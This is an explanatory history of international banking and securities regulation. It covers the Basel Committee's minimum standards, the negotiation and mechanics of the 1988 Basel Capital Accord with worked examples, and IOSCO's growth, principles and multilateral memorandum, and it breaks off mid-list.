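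Under the 1983 principles, host supervisors were already supposed to keep out or restrict a bank like this. GAO's interviews with Committee members had shown why that was hard. A foreign supervisor could look impressive on an organisation chart but be ineffective in practice, and telling another country that its supervision was inadequate was a diplomatic problem. Some members believed their own laws would not let them reject a bank on those grounds, and others had a tradition of admitting foreign banks freely.

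In July 1992 the Committee turned some of its principles into standards that G10 supervisors "expect each other to observe". The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) sets out four:

1. Every international bank should have a home supervisor capable of consolidated supervision.
2. A bank needs the consent of both its home and its host supervisor before it opens an office abroad.
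3. Home supervisors should have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices.
4. A host supervisor that finds any of these standards unmet may impose restrictions, including a ban on new offices.

The second standard covers banking groups that span several countries. If a bank chartered in country B belongs to a group based in country A and wants to open an office in country C, the supervisor in C needs to know that the supervisors in both A and B have agreed. The Committee also treated a supervisor that raised no objection to the Concordat's division of duties as having accepted it, so that supervisor could not later claim it had never taken on those duties.

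The standards still let a host supervisor admit a bank that failed the tests, if the supervisor was willing to oversee the local offices itself. The members also decided that they could not yet make information sharing a minimum standard, and left it to be settled case by case. The paper refers to "recent developments" without naming BCCI.

Congress had already acted in the largest host market, passing the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act in 1991. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1992) told banks in April 1992 that the United States would now admit a foreign bank only if its home authorities supervised its whole worldwide business. The interim rules took effect immediately, three months before the Committee published its standards. The idea that hosts should judge home supervisors had come from Basel years earlier, so the Committee and the United States probably influenced each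 other. In the mid-1980s, several members had told GAO that writing minimum standards for supervisors would exceed the Committee's authority or infringe national sovereignty. By 1992, after a major bank had failed in scandal and the United States had legislated, these objections no longer stopped the members.

### Lending to indebted countries, 1976–82

Supervisors were less willing to restrain what their own banks did abroad. Private lending to developing countries grew by over 30% a year from 1972 to 1981, according to Hackney and Shafer's *The Regulation of International Banking* (1986). This lending exposed banks to *country risk*, the danger that borrowers in a whole country, including its government, stop paying foreign lenders. The Committee discussed this risk well before the crisis of 1982, but archive records from 1976 to 1982 show that its members resisted common rules on the lending.

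They did agree on advice and statistics. In November 1979 the Committee produced a paper on supervising country risk, which GAO described as one of several identifying good practices for banks and supervisors to consider. The Governors had asked in 1978 for a uniform way to report how much banks relied on short-term money to fund long-term international loans. Members agreed on one in September 1980, and the BIS began collecting the figures in 1981. One explanation of the crisis is that individual banks didn't know how fast their competitors were lending, especially at short term. If that is right, the statistics addressed a real cause but arrived only about a year before the crisis, too late to change much.

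The public seems to have had little idea what the Committee covered. In July 1982, a British MP worried about loans to Poland, Romania and Argentina asked the Chancellor to raise the adequacy of the 1975 "concordat known as the Cooke committee" (Hansard, 1982). The Concordat set no limits on lending to any country.

Without outside pressure, the members compared notes and improved their data but would not bind one another on business that mattered to their own banks. Officials would also have found it awkward to publish a limit on loans to particular countries, since it would have revealed which governments they expected to default, and it isn't clear that a limit agreed in 1979 would have been a good one. Still, the revisions of 1983 and 1992 each followed a failure that embarrassed someone in particular. Nothing comparable had happened on country risk before 1982, and it took the debt crisis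 to push the members towards common capital rules.

### Telling a useful information club from an idle one

Regular meetings and published papers are weak evidence that a club is useful, because a club that achieves little can produce both. In 1984 the Committee invited supervisors everywhere to fill in questionnaires about how they worked, so that others could judge them. GAO expected the answers to give only a preliminary indication, normally not enough for a definite judgement.

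It is a better sign if members call each other about a particular bank in trouble. Cooke wrote that personal contacts had brought "rapid and effective co-operation" in a number of cases, and Hackney and Shafer call them a de facto early warning system. But Hackney and Shafer cite Cooke's paper for this, so the evidence comes largely from a chairman describing his own committee. Outsiders could hardly check his account. GAO had no direct access to the Committee's work, and its request to attend the 1984 conference was refused.

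Domestic changes are easier to verify. Outsiders can find the new British reporting rules and the Swiss provisions of 1980, which took the authorities and the banks some effort. It is weaker evidence of the club's influence when a country's practice merely matches its principles. GAO's *International Banking* (1986) found American supervision consistent with the Committee's principles in many respects, but American banks had been consolidating their accounts since before the Committee recommended it.

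The best sign that an agreement is working is that members do things they would rather avoid, such as refusing a licence or passing on bad news about one of their own banks. The Committee's record on this was mixed. In its 1990 supplement, fifteen years after the first Concordat, the Committee complained that it was still "too easy for banks of doubtful standing" to open offices in some countries, though the complaint shows that the Committee was at least looking at results. In 1996 a working group that included supervisors from offshore centres reported on the remaining obstacles to consolidated supervision and planned a survey of progress before the next world conference in 1998.

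## The two-country deal behind the 1988 Basel Capital Accord

American banks had thin capital when the Latin American debt crisis began in 1982. Their capital had been shrinking as a share of assets since the 1960s, fastest between 1971 and 1973, according to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024). The average Swiss capital ratio halved between 1940 and 1970, and the average doesn't show how steeply the ratio fell at the big banks. The British ratio jumped to 7.4% in 1969, but mostly because banks disclosed previously hidden reserves, so comparing ratios across countries was risky.

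When the debtor countries ran into trouble, losses on the loans of the 1970s threatened to use up this capital. Blom (2011), in *Banking on the public*, writes that the crisis took the American banking system to the brink of bankruptcy. The US government wanted the IMF to lend more to the debtors so they could keep paying the banks. That required a larger American contribution to the IMF, which Congress had to approve. The chairman of the House Banking Committee doubted that voters would like an "international bailout for adventurous U.S. bankers".

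American regulators tried to head off legislation with a five-point plan that called for more analysis and disclosure but set no minimum capital ratio. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that heavier capital requirements would weaken American banks against foreign rivals. The banks rejected even the five points. Bankers had also successfully challenged the regulators' legal authority to set capital levels, and Blom thinks this victory tipped Congress towards strict rules. Congress approved the IMF money and passed the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, which gave capital requirements for American banks a legal basis. To address the concern about foreign rivals, Congress also told the Federal Reserve to seek agreement with other countries on minimum standards.

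### Slow talks in Basel

Volcker presented his plan to the Basel Committee in March 1984, and an insider later described the reaction as a yawn. That year he also proposed a minimum capital level of 5% of total assets to the G10 Governors, who rejected it.

Their lack of interest was understandable. The Committee had already tried to define bank capital, and it had satisfied everyone with a definition that had six tiers and seven categories of asset and left each country's rules unchanged. The European Economic Community was working on its own common ratios. The members also disagreed about what counted as capital. British supervisors regarded *subordinated debt*, which a failed bank repays only after its depositors and other creditors, as comparable to shareholders' money. Switzerland had allowed its banks to count hidden reserves since 1961. Goodhart's *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*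 describes early work in which the members listed their differing approaches to subordinated debt without trying to agree on the best one.

The technical work was ahead of the politics. After 1977 an advisory committee of the EEC devised a ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, with a weight of 0% for claims on favoured governments, 20% for claims on banks in the same group of countries and 100% for most other assets. The committee used the ratio only to observe banks and set no minimum. France introduced a risk-related standard in 1979 and Britain in 1980. These ideas moved easily between the European and Basel groups because their memberships overlapped. From 1984 the Basel Committee measured the capital of large international banks under several definitions, and by 1985 a total ratio of 10% was under discussion.

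The United States still compared capital with total assets. A bank needed as much capital behind a Treasury bond as behind a loan to a struggling company, which gave it little reason to hold safe, low-yielding assets. The ratio also left out *off-balance-sheet* business, meaning promises that don't appear among a bank's assets, such as standby letters of credit, in which a bank agrees to pay if its customer does not. At the ten largest American banking organisations, standby letters of credit grew from 7.6% of total assets at the end of 1981 to 11.6% in mid-1985. Over the same period, the face value of their foreign exchange contracts reached 105% of total assets (Federal Reserve Bank of New York *Quarterly Review*, 1988).

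In January 1986 the three federal bank regulators proposed a risk-weighted measure. Most of the banks and others who commented supported the idea in principle, but many objected that foreign competitors would face nothing similar, particularly on off-balance-sheet business. The Basel Committee published a paper on off-balance-sheet business that March, but it was of limited help to the Americans because the Committee said it did not mean to prescribe anything.

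### A draft from two financial centres

In the autumn of 1986 the American authorities put their own proposal on hold and began talks with the Bank of England. Britain was the obvious partner because London and New York were the leading international banking centres, and London had more American banks than any other European city. The British also already weighted assets by risk and were revising their system to cover more off-balance-sheet business. Banks in both countries encouraged a deal. Blom suggests that British hesitation about harmonised European rules may also have contributed.

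After three months of talks, the two countries announced a joint proposal on 8 January 1987. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) summarised it for British banks. The proposal had five risk weights (0, 10, 25, 50 and 100%) and converted off-balance-sheet promises into equivalent loans. It divided capital into two classes and limited how much of the weaker class a bank could count. The authorities would publish one minimum ratio for all banks in both countries and set each bank a confidential ratio, usually well above the minimum.

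The deal left some points open. The notice gave no figure for the common minimum, and a joint task force was still working out how to treat *swaps* (contracts to exchange one stream of interest payments for another) and currency contracts. Its proposal came in March. Banks had until 16 April to comment. The Bank of England wrote that it hoped other countries, "notably Japan", would be able to follow.

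The minimum would apply to all banks in both countries, which on a plain reading included the local subsidiaries of foreign banks. The notice contained no threat, but Blom describes a "not-always-subtle" threat to close the two main financial centres to banks whose supervisors did not join. A country that stayed out would also lose its chance to influence a rule its banks might have to follow.

The threat was weaker than it looked, though. Lichtenstein (1988), in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*, points out that the American agencies deferred final action on the joint proposal until more countries joined. American banks had complained about being regulated alone, and a rule covering only the United States and Britain would have answered only part of that complaint. The two governments needed other countries to join almost as much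 as those countries needed access to London and New York.

### How Japan came in

Talks with Japan began in late 1986, before the British and Americans had announced anything. The main dispute was over Japanese banks' large holdings of company shares. The banks recorded these shares at their purchase price, often far below the current price, and sold some when they needed to cover losses. The unrecorded gains were called hidden reserves. Japan's recent guidelines let its international banks count 70% of these gains as capital, while the British and American rules didn't count any of them.

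Accounts differ on how willing Japan was. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that senior Japanese officials had expressed, in public and in private, their commitment to stronger banks and closer cooperation. Blom, drawing on later research, reports that the Japanese finance ministry did not think its banks needed more capital, and that American authorities held up licences for several Japanese banks while British and American policymakers made pointed statements. The New York article appeared within months of the agreement, when its publisher had reason to be polite about a partner. But its dates show that Japan was already in talks before the joint proposal existed, so the proposal cannot have prompted Japan to start talking.

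The three countries agreed by September 1987. The Japanese banks' association had petitioned the Federal Reserve directly about the hidden reserves, and the negotiators settled on counting 45% of the gains as capital. Share prices had risen so much that Japanese banks could still reach 8%, the figure then emerging from the parallel talks in Basel.

### Twelve countries and a draft

The Basel Committee took up the joint proposal early in 1987. Blom writes that the Committee decided to negotiate in January, and the New York Fed describes discussions at a meeting in April. Serious bargaining among all twelve member countries started only after the three-way deal, and the Committee published its consultative paper on 10 December. Some of the smaller members were unhappy. Markus Lusser, vice-president of the Swiss National Bank, warned that "the willingness to co-operate internationally could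 suffer damage in the long run".

Defining capital was the hardest problem, because a change in the definition could make a whole country's banks look stronger or weaker. Ordinary shareholders' equity was the only item that every supervisor accepted. The Committee therefore put equity and published reserves into a first tier and allowed other items that various countries already counted into a second. The final text names several national instruments that combine features of debt and shares, including *titres participatifs* in France, *Genussscheine* in Germany, perpetual debt in Britain and mandatory convertible debt in the United States. French banks had built up large reserves against bad loans after the debt crisis, and France wanted these to count. The Committee counted general reserves up to a limit but excluded reserves set aside for known losses, since those can't absorb new ones.

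The 8% figure was also a compromise. Goodhart argues that it "emerged naturally", because most banks' ratios already lay between 7% and 10%. Drach's archival work, summarised by Amrein, shows a little more bargaining. After the 10% of 1985, a figure of 9% was under discussion in 1987. The Committee's calculations showed that French and Japanese banks fell short of the levels being discussed. British and American banks met them only if subordinated debt counted, and Swiss banks had little difficulty meeting them.

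Consultation changed the proposal relatively little, partly because many banks hoped to get what they wanted when their own country wrote its rules. The largest change concerned country risk. In December the Committee had offered a choice between treating claims on a bank's own country more lightly than claims on all foreign countries and drawing up a list of countries with good credit. The banking associations of every G10 country asked for a list. A simple split between home and abroad would also have conflicted with the rules of the European Community, to which seven G10 members belonged, because the Community was committed to treating claims on all its governments and banks alike.

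The Committee chose members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, along with any country that had a special lending arrangement with the IMF. In a note of 11 July 1988, the Basle Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, the members admitted that the line was "clearly defined, albeit arbitrary". (Basle is the older English spelling of Basel.)

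The G10 Governors approved the Accord that month. The table compares it with the British-American proposal, using the published texts and the New York Fed's account of the negotiation.

| Issue | Joint proposal, early 1987 | Accord, July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum ratio | One common figure, not yet set | 8%, at least half in Tier 1 |
| Unrealised gains on shares | Not recognised by either country's rules | 45% of the gain, in Tier 2 |
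| Home mortgages | No reduced weight | 50% |
| Country risk | No distinction between countries | Lower weights for the OECD group |
| Intangible assets | All deducted from capital | Only goodwill deducted |
| Unused loan commitments | Counted at 50% if over five years, 25% if one to five years, 10% if reviewable every year | Counted at 50% if over one year, otherwise at zero |
| Swaps and currency contracts | Current market value plus an allowance for future changes | The same method, or a simpler one based on face value |

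The other ten countries kept the structure of the US-UK deal but changed much of the detail, and several of their changes helped banking systems unlike the British and American ones. European supervisors got a lower risk weight for mortgages after pointing out that losses on them had been low in most industrial countries. Some supervisors thought the method for swaps was too complicated for banks that did few of them, and got a simpler alternative. The US agencies were free to be stricter, and at first planned to keep the 100% weight on American mortgages.

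Two members still disagreed with parts of the accord, and the Committee included their objections in the text without naming the countries. One held that only Tier 1 should count as capital and said it would keep pressing for this. It was probably West Germany, which had argued for a stricter definition throughout. Another wanted the lower mortgage weight to cover other property loans, up to 60% of a strictly assessed value. Publishing an objection had little downside for the Committee and allowed a country that had lost the argument to sign anyway.

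### What the Accord requires

The Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) sets a minimum capital requirement for internationally active banks, calculated in three parts, and leaves countries free to ask for more.

1. Work out the bank's capital. *Tier 1* consists of shareholders' equity and published reserves, less goodwill. *Tier 2* consists of items such as hidden reserves, general loan-loss reserves, subordinated debt and 45% of unrealised gains on shares. Tier 2 can't count for more than Tier 1, and subordinated debt can't count for more than half of Tier 1.
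2. Multiply each asset by its risk weight (0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%) and add up the results. Off-balance-sheet promises come in too, after conversion into an equivalent amount of lending.
3. Divide capital by risk-weighted assets. The result must be at least 8%, and Tier 1 alone must come to at least 4%.

Take a bank with 100 in each of four kinds of asset. The amounts could be in millions of any currency.

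| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own government's bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Claims on OECD banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Total | 400 | | 170 |

The bank needs capital of 0.08 × 170 = 13.6, of which at least 6.8 must be Tier 1. If it holds exactly 6.8 of Tier 1, at most 3.4 of the rest can be subordinated debt. The required 13.6 is 3.4% of the bank's total assets. If the bank sells its government bonds and lends the money to companies, its total assets stay at 400, but its risk-weighted assets rise to 270 and required capital to 21.6. Under the old American ratio, the requirement would not have changed.

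Suppose the original bank also promises to lend a company 100 at any time in the next two years. The Accord counts half of an unused commitment that runs for more than a year, so risk-weighted assets rise by 50 and required capital by 4, to 17.6. A commitment of a year or less adds nothing, so banks have a reason to offer commitments of just under a year and keep renewing them.

The weights were deliberately simple. Every company loan carried a 100% weight, whether the borrower was very safe or close to bankruptcy. The Committee later tried to fix this in Basel II. The 1988 rules also dealt almost entirely with *credit risk*, the danger that a borrower won't pay. The Committee couldn't agree on how to cover losses from changes in interest rates, so it let each country give government bonds either a zero weight or a low one.

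The concession to Japan made a bank's capital depend on the stock market. Suppose a Japanese bank has Tier 1 capital of 100 and holds shares that it bought for 100 and could now sell for 300. It can count 90 of the 200 gain as Tier 2, whereas the earlier Japanese guidelines would have allowed 140. Its total capital of 190 supports 190 / 0.08 = 2,375 of risk-weighted assets. If the shares fall to 200, the countable gain drops to 45 and the bank can support only 1,812.5. If it was already at its limit, it must raise 45 of new capital or cut its company loans by more than 560, probably when other Japanese banks are having to do the same. The Committee said it applied the 55% discount because share prices are volatile and gains are taxed on sale, but the part of the gain that counts as capital can still disappear in a crash.

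Banks had four and a half years to adjust. There was no formal minimum until the end of 1990, although the Committee expected banks below the standard not to let their capital fall, and some members considered 5% a reasonable short-term goal for the weakest. An interim minimum of 7.25% applied from the end of 1990, or about 12.3 for the bank with four kinds of asset. The full 8% applied from the end of 1992. The American agencies completed their version in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. In September 1993 the Basel Committee announced that the G10's internationally active banks were meeting the minimum, though this does not show that it made them safer. Countries outside the G10 also adopted the standard.

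### Rival explanations of the agreement

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein gave the first well-known explanation. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) argues that governments overcame their reluctance to be stricter than their rivals because of market changes, growing shared knowledge about the risks, and leadership by the United States and Britain.

Shared knowledge explains the form of the Accord rather well. By the mid-1980s officials in several countries had independently settled on risk weights, and the EEC's three weights of 0, 20 and 100% all reappear in the 1988 list. But shared knowledge doesn't explain the timing. Much of it was already available in March 1984, when the Committee showed no interest in Volcker's plan, so something else must have changed before January 1987.

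Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, attribute the change to American pressure, which they trace to domestic politics. In their account, Congress wanted to punish the banks for the debt crisis without handicapping them against foreign rivals, and an international standard would bind those rivals too. They argue that the other countries agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to remove the status quo as an option. Before 1987, a government that disliked a common rule could refuse, and its banks carried on as before. After the British-American deal, refusing meant that its banks might face a rule in New York and London that it had no part in writing. A government could then choose to sign even if it would have preferred no agreement at all.

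The early part of the story fits this account closely. Congress tied the IMF money to tougher rules, and American banks asked for foreign banks to face the same costs. The licence delays are hard to read as anything but pressure. The evidence that the Accord shifted costs onto foreign banks is weaker. Japan, the obvious target, obtained a definition of capital that would let its banks meet the standard with existing gains on their shareholdings. France, whose banks also looked short of capital, got some of those banks' loan-loss reserves counted. Blom adds that off-the-record interviews from the 1990s contradict the view that the Americans passed the costs to competitors. Anonymous recollections aren't strong evidence, since few officials would admit to having lost, but these agree with the text of the Accord. A better test would be how much new capital each country's banks had to raise by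 1992 because of the rule.

The American position had also changed. In 1984 Volcker was asking for a flat ratio of capital to total assets, but by 1986 the American agencies had a risk-weighted proposal that resembled the British system, partly to bring the United States closer to other countries. Even if the United States imposed the Accord on other countries, it had first adopted a method like theirs.

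Drach (2016), in *Liberté surveillée, supervision bancaire et globalisation financière au Comité de Bâle, 1974-1988*, uses the archives of central banks, international organisations and commercial banks. He agrees that American pressure after the debt crisis mattered, but denies that "Anglo-Saxon" pressure alone produced the Accord. Most member countries wanted their banks to have more capital, the Europeans were already working towards common ratios, and supervisors everywhere had come to see capital as their main tool. The discussion of a 10% ratio in 1985 supports his view, because it came before the British-American talks and the figure was higher than the one the members eventually accepted.

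But the members had wanted that for years without acting on it. They went from indifference to a published agreement in under four years, and most of the progress came in the eleven months after the joint proposal. Amrein describes the proposal as a *fait accompli* that greatly accelerated the Committee's work. Pressure seems the best explanation of why they agreed in 1987, though the earlier technical work gave them something sensible to agree on. Without the pressure, the European Community would probably have gone ahead with its own ratio, and there might have been separate European and American standards. Instead, the Community's 1989 laws mostly copied the Accord.

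### What starting with two countries bought, and what it cost

The clearest gain was speed: two delegations with similar systems agreed on a structure in three months, after twelve had failed to do so in several years. They could also keep the structure simple. The Committee's earlier attempt had grown to six tiers of capital to accommodate every member's favourite item. This time the other members joined after the two delegations had settled on two tiers, and they had to fit their items into those.

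The draft also changed what the members discussed. In 1984 they had been asked whether they wanted a common minimum, and doing nothing was easiest. In 1987 they had weights and definitions to object to, and a Belgian or Dutch supervisor who thought the treatment of swaps too complicated could propose a simpler one. Several such objections improved the rule, and governments outside the original pair could then show their banks a concession they had won.

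Not every pair of countries could do the same. New York and London mattered to every large international bank, so other governments couldn't ignore what the United States and Britain did. The two countries also started from similar methods and had support from their own banks. A pair without those advantages could still write a useful draft, but other countries would be free to ignore it.

The main political drawback was resentment, and Lusser's complaint shows that it was real. It did no visible damage to the Accord, since Switzerland signed along with everyone else. But a small country with well-capitalised banks had little to lose from an 8% minimum, and it might have reacted differently to a rule that cost its banks money. The larger members could also negotiate changes. The Committee sent its draft to supervisors outside the G10, but they had no vote.

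A rule drafted by two countries may also suit only their banking systems. The wider negotiation corrected much of this problem for the countries that took part, as the mortgage and swap rules show. It did not do the same for countries outside the Committee, and on country risk it made their position worse. The January 1987 proposal had no country categories and left supervisors to judge that risk bank by bank. Under the final Accord, a bank that lent 100 for two years to a bank in an OECD country needed 1.6 of capital. If the borrower was a bank outside the group, however sound, the lender needed 8. Blom notes that none of the countries disadvantaged by this distinction took part in the negotiations.

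## How IOSCO grew from a regional association into a global standard setter

Securities regulators oversee markets in shares, bonds and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). They check what companies tell investors, license brokers and investigate fraud. In 1974, the year the G10 Governors set up the Basel Committee, regulators from the Americas met in Caracas for the first Inter-American Conference of Securities Commissions. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private business, sponsored and paid for it. According to *IOSCO* (Marcacci, 2012), the first members came from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Panama, the United States, Venezuela and two Canadian provinces, Ontario and Quebec. The French regulator attended as an observer.

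Egli Costi (2015), in *Institutional Evolution and Characteristics of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO)*, quotes Verdier's view that securities regulators came together because they increasingly faced the same problems, especially with cross-border transactions. The sponsor's business was private investment in poorer countries, so it probably also hoped that better regulators would help local stock markets grow. No collapse had prompted the meeting, and no group of governors had ordered it. The conference was so informal in its first decade that documents from before 1987 are hard to find.

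### From Quito to Madrid

In April 1983, eleven agencies from North and South America met in Quito and decided to open the association to regulators worldwide. CLMR's *IOSCO I*, a short history published by an Australian research centre, attributes the decision to changes in the markets. Governments were changing their currency controls, and new technology and new financial products were linking national markets, so each regulator had less control over its own. The history adds that the regulators wanted their own markets to attract investors' money.

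Regulators from France, Indonesia, South Korea and the United Kingdom joined IOSCO in 1984. *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial supervisor KNF, dates the decision to create a permanent secretariat to the Paris conference of July 1986, the first held outside the Americas. The secretariat opened in Montreal, and Quebec gave IOSCO legal status as a non-profit body in 1987.

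IOSCO later moved to Madrid. Marcacci dates the move to 1999 and Egli Costi to 2001. The members voted for it in May 1999 and Spain passed a law recognising IOSCO that December, so the office probably moved in 2001. The office had only three permanent staff in 2000, 18 people at the end of 2010 (including officials on loan from members) and close to 30 by 2015.

In 1994 IOSCO had 70 ordinary members (government regulators with a vote), which covered about 85% of the world's securities markets. IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists 129, covering more than 95%. Nearly all the large markets had joined by the mid-1990s, and most of the growth since then has come from small ones. They add little to IOSCO's share of world trading, but they matter a good deal if the aim is to leave fraudsters no market where they can escape regulators.

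### Small committees inside an open association

Each ordinary member has one vote in the Presidents Committee, the annual meeting of the heads of all member agencies. A meeting of a hundred agencies would struggle to draft a text, though it can approve one. In the 1980s the members elected an Executive Committee of eight to run IOSCO between conferences, and by 1996 it had grown to 19, mostly because each region wanted more seats.

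A different group, the Technical Committee, wrote most of IOSCO's main documents. The Executive Committee created it in May 1987 to review problems with issuing and trading securities across borders and to propose practical solutions. The Technical Committee was made up of regulators from the larger and more international markets. It chose its own members and set its own agenda, and it did not invite Brazil, China and India to join until 2009.

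The other members had an Emerging Markets Committee, with working groups on almost the same subjects as the Technical Committee's. It trained officials, shared experience and wrote some minimum standards of its own. Marcacci describes the Technical Committee as a group of "elite regulators" with the main regulatory powers. In his account, the emerging markets' role was to participate, because IOSCO could not issue standards in the name of the whole institution without them. His description is harsh, but the arrangement did let about 18 agencies draft texts that more than 100 then adopted. A regulator from a small market could vote against a draft at the annual conference, but by then it had little chance of changing the wording.

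In May 2012, at a conference in Beijing, IOSCO merged the Technical Committee, the Executive Committee and the advisory board of the Emerging Markets Committee into a single IOSCO Board. Since October 2014 the Board has had 34 members, 18 nominated and 16 elected by regional and other committees. Most of the nominated seats are allocated by market size. The first list of jurisdictions chosen this way had seventeen members, the same as the old Technical Committee except that South Korea had replaced Mexico. The large markets therefore kept their seats, but they now work with elected members from the start of a project. The Emerging Markets Committee continues as the Growth and Emerging Markets Committee, with 117 members.

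A standard now starts in one of eight policy committees staffed by specialists from the member agencies. The committee usually publishes a draft for comment, and the Board approves the final text. The Presidents Committee adopts the most important documents itself. Roberta Karmel, a former American securities regulator whom Egli Costi quotes, thought this reliance on voluntary consent had an advantage, because by the time members agree on something, they tend to have the will to adopt it at home.

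### The capital talks that failed

IOSCO's most ambitious early project was a common capital minimum for securities firms, which trade shares and bonds for customers and on their own account. The 1988 Basel Accord did not cover *market risk*, the danger that the shares and bonds a firm holds will fall in price. Many European banks traded securities and competed with specialised firms that had different regulators and rules. The European Community was drafting a law to set capital requirements for both. By early 1992 the Basel Committee and IOSCO's Technical Committee were trying to agree on a worldwide minimum for banks and securities firms.

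The proposal used what regulators called the building-block approach, which had support in Britain and the rest of the Community. For shares it set two separate charges:

1. A charge for *specific risk*, the danger that one company's shares move differently from the market. The firm adds together its long positions (shares it owns) and its short positions (shares it has sold without owning them, which lose money if the price rises) and pays a percentage of the total.
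2. A charge for *general market risk*, the danger that all shares move together. The firm subtracts its short positions from its long ones and pays a percentage of the difference.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator, used a different method. It required a large firm to hold capital equal to 15% of the larger side of its share portfolio, long or short, plus 15% of the amount by which the smaller side exceeded a quarter of the larger.

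The table compares the two, using charges of 4% for specific risk and 8% for general market risk, the figures the Basel Committee published in 1993 for a diversified portfolio of easily sold shares. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Portfolio | Building blocks | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|
| Long 100, short 0 | 4% × 100 + 8% × 100 = 12 | 15% × 100 = 15 |
| Long 100, short 100 | 4% × 200 + 8% × 0 = 8 | 15% × 100 + 15% × 75 = 26.25 |

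The two methods require similar amounts of capital for the first portfolio, but for the second, the building blocks require about 70% less than the SEC's rule. Richard Breeden, who chaired both the SEC and IOSCO's Technical Committee, refused to accept a minimum for securities firms so far below the American one. The talks broke down around IOSCO's annual conference in London in October 1992.

Both sides had a case. A firm with equal long and short positions is protected if the whole market falls, and the SEC's rule oddly made it hold more capital than a firm that had simply bet on rising prices. But the long and short positions are in different shares, and they may not offset each other if the firm has to close them all in a panic. The regulators also had different aims, since bank supervisors mainly wanted capital to keep a bank in business, while the SEC wanted a failing firm to have enough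 easily sold assets to pay its customers and shut down.

The SEC could have accepted a worldwide minimum and kept its stricter rule, just as countries could require more capital than the Basel Accord did. But accepting the minimum would probably have made the stricter rule harder to defend politically, because American firms could have pointed to an international standard, endorsed by their own regulator, that required a third as much capital for some portfolios.

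The 1988 bank agreement had grown out of a joint British-American draft, but in 1992 the two countries, which had the largest financial centres, were on opposite sides. Nobody was pressing the SEC for a deal the way Congress had pressed the American bank regulators. The Europeans could also manage without an agreement because they had their own law nearly ready, which the Community adopted in March 1993.

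IOSCO's wide membership can't explain the failure, because the negotiators came from the Technical Committee and the Basel Committee. These committees represented a small group of rich countries, mostly the same ones that had agreed on the 8% ratio four years earlier. Even this small group could not agree when its most important member preferred its own rule.

The Basel Committee went ahead alone, proposing market-risk rules for banks in April 1993 and issuing them in January 1996. Securities firms never got a worldwide minimum capital standard. Kapstein, the political scientist who wrote about the 1988 Accord, claimed in a 1996 article that IOSCO had adopted capital rules for investment banks similar to the Basel Committee's. Egli Costi quotes the claim without correcting it, but it doesn't fit the outcome of the talks. Securities firms in Europe did have common rules by then, but those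 came from European Community law.

The two committees did later write a joint standard. In 2011 the G20 leaders asked them for common rules on margin for derivatives contracts that don't go through a clearing house. Margin is the collateral that the two firms in a contract post against losses. The committees released the final framework in September 2013. Margin was a narrower subject than capital, but heads of government had asked for the rules after a crisis, so it was harder for any regulator to withdraw than it had been for the SEC in 1992.

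### The Objectives and Principles of 1998

IOSCO's next large project set out principles instead of numerical requirements. In September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, the members met in Nairobi and adopted the *Objectives and Principles of Securities Regulation*. It names three objectives: protecting investors, keeping markets fair, efficient and transparent, and reducing systemic risk (the danger that trouble at one firm or market spreads to the rest). Its thirty principles describe what a country needs to meet these objectives. One requires a regulator to be "operationally independent and accountable", and another requires it to have the power to share both public and confidential information with foreign regulators.

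IOSCO kept the principles broad because it believed there was no single right way to regulate securities, and it wanted a text that would suit countries with very different laws and markets. Britain and the United States could both comply with a principle on the soundness of brokers without agreeing on how much capital a broker needs, which makes the principles a much weaker standard than the 8% ratio.

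The principles became influential partly because other organisations needed something like them. The IMF and the World Bank use them when they assess countries' financial systems, and in 2003 IOSCO added a method for judging how far a country has put them into practice. Egli Costi quotes a World Bank lawyer who called IOSCO "the standard for securities market reform". A country rebuilding its securities law after 1998 could copy the principles and expect a better assessment, and officials with few staff had an outline to start from.

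Marcacci criticises the principles because he thinks they assume that well-informed investors will price securities correctly, so regulators mainly have to make sure that companies disclose enough. After the 2007–09 crisis cast doubt on that assumption, IOSCO added eight principles in 2010 on matters such as hedge funds, credit rating agencies, conflicts of interest and systemic risk. This brought the total to 38, but IOSCO did not change its three objectives.

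### What the 2002 memorandum does

Investigators often need records held in another country, so in the 1980s regulators began to sign bilateral memoranda of understanding, such as the one between the SEC and Brazil's regulator in 1988. Linking every pair among 130 authorities would take 130 × 129 / 2 = 8,385 separate agreements. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, IOSCO combined its existing resolutions on cooperation into one text that any qualified member could sign. The members endorsed this Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding in May 2002.

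Suppose that somebody in country B buys a large number of a company's shares the day before a takeover bid, through a local broker and in the name of a local holding company. The shares trade in country A, whose regulator suspects *insider dealing*, meaning trading on confidential information. If both regulators have signed the memorandum:

1. A's regulator sends a written request to the contact office of B's regulator.
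2. B's regulator collects the broker's records of the order, the related bank records and the name of the person who controls the holding company.
3. B's regulator can also take a statement from that person.
4. It sends the results to A's regulator, which must keep them confidential and may use them only for the purposes that the memorandum allows.

Under IOSCO's memorandum, B's regulator may not refuse to help on the ground that the trade would have been legal in B. This is a demanding promise because it commits an authority to spend staff time on conduct that its own law permits. But the memorandum is soft law and doesn't override domestic law, so B's regulator gives as much help as its own law allows.

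A promise like this is of little use if a country's law forbids its regulator to look at bank records, so IOSCO checks an authority's legal powers before letting it sign.

### How an authority gets in

IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for applicants, goes through a questionnaire of nine questions. The applicant has to answer each one by pointing to specific laws and enclosing the text. It must show that it can do the following:

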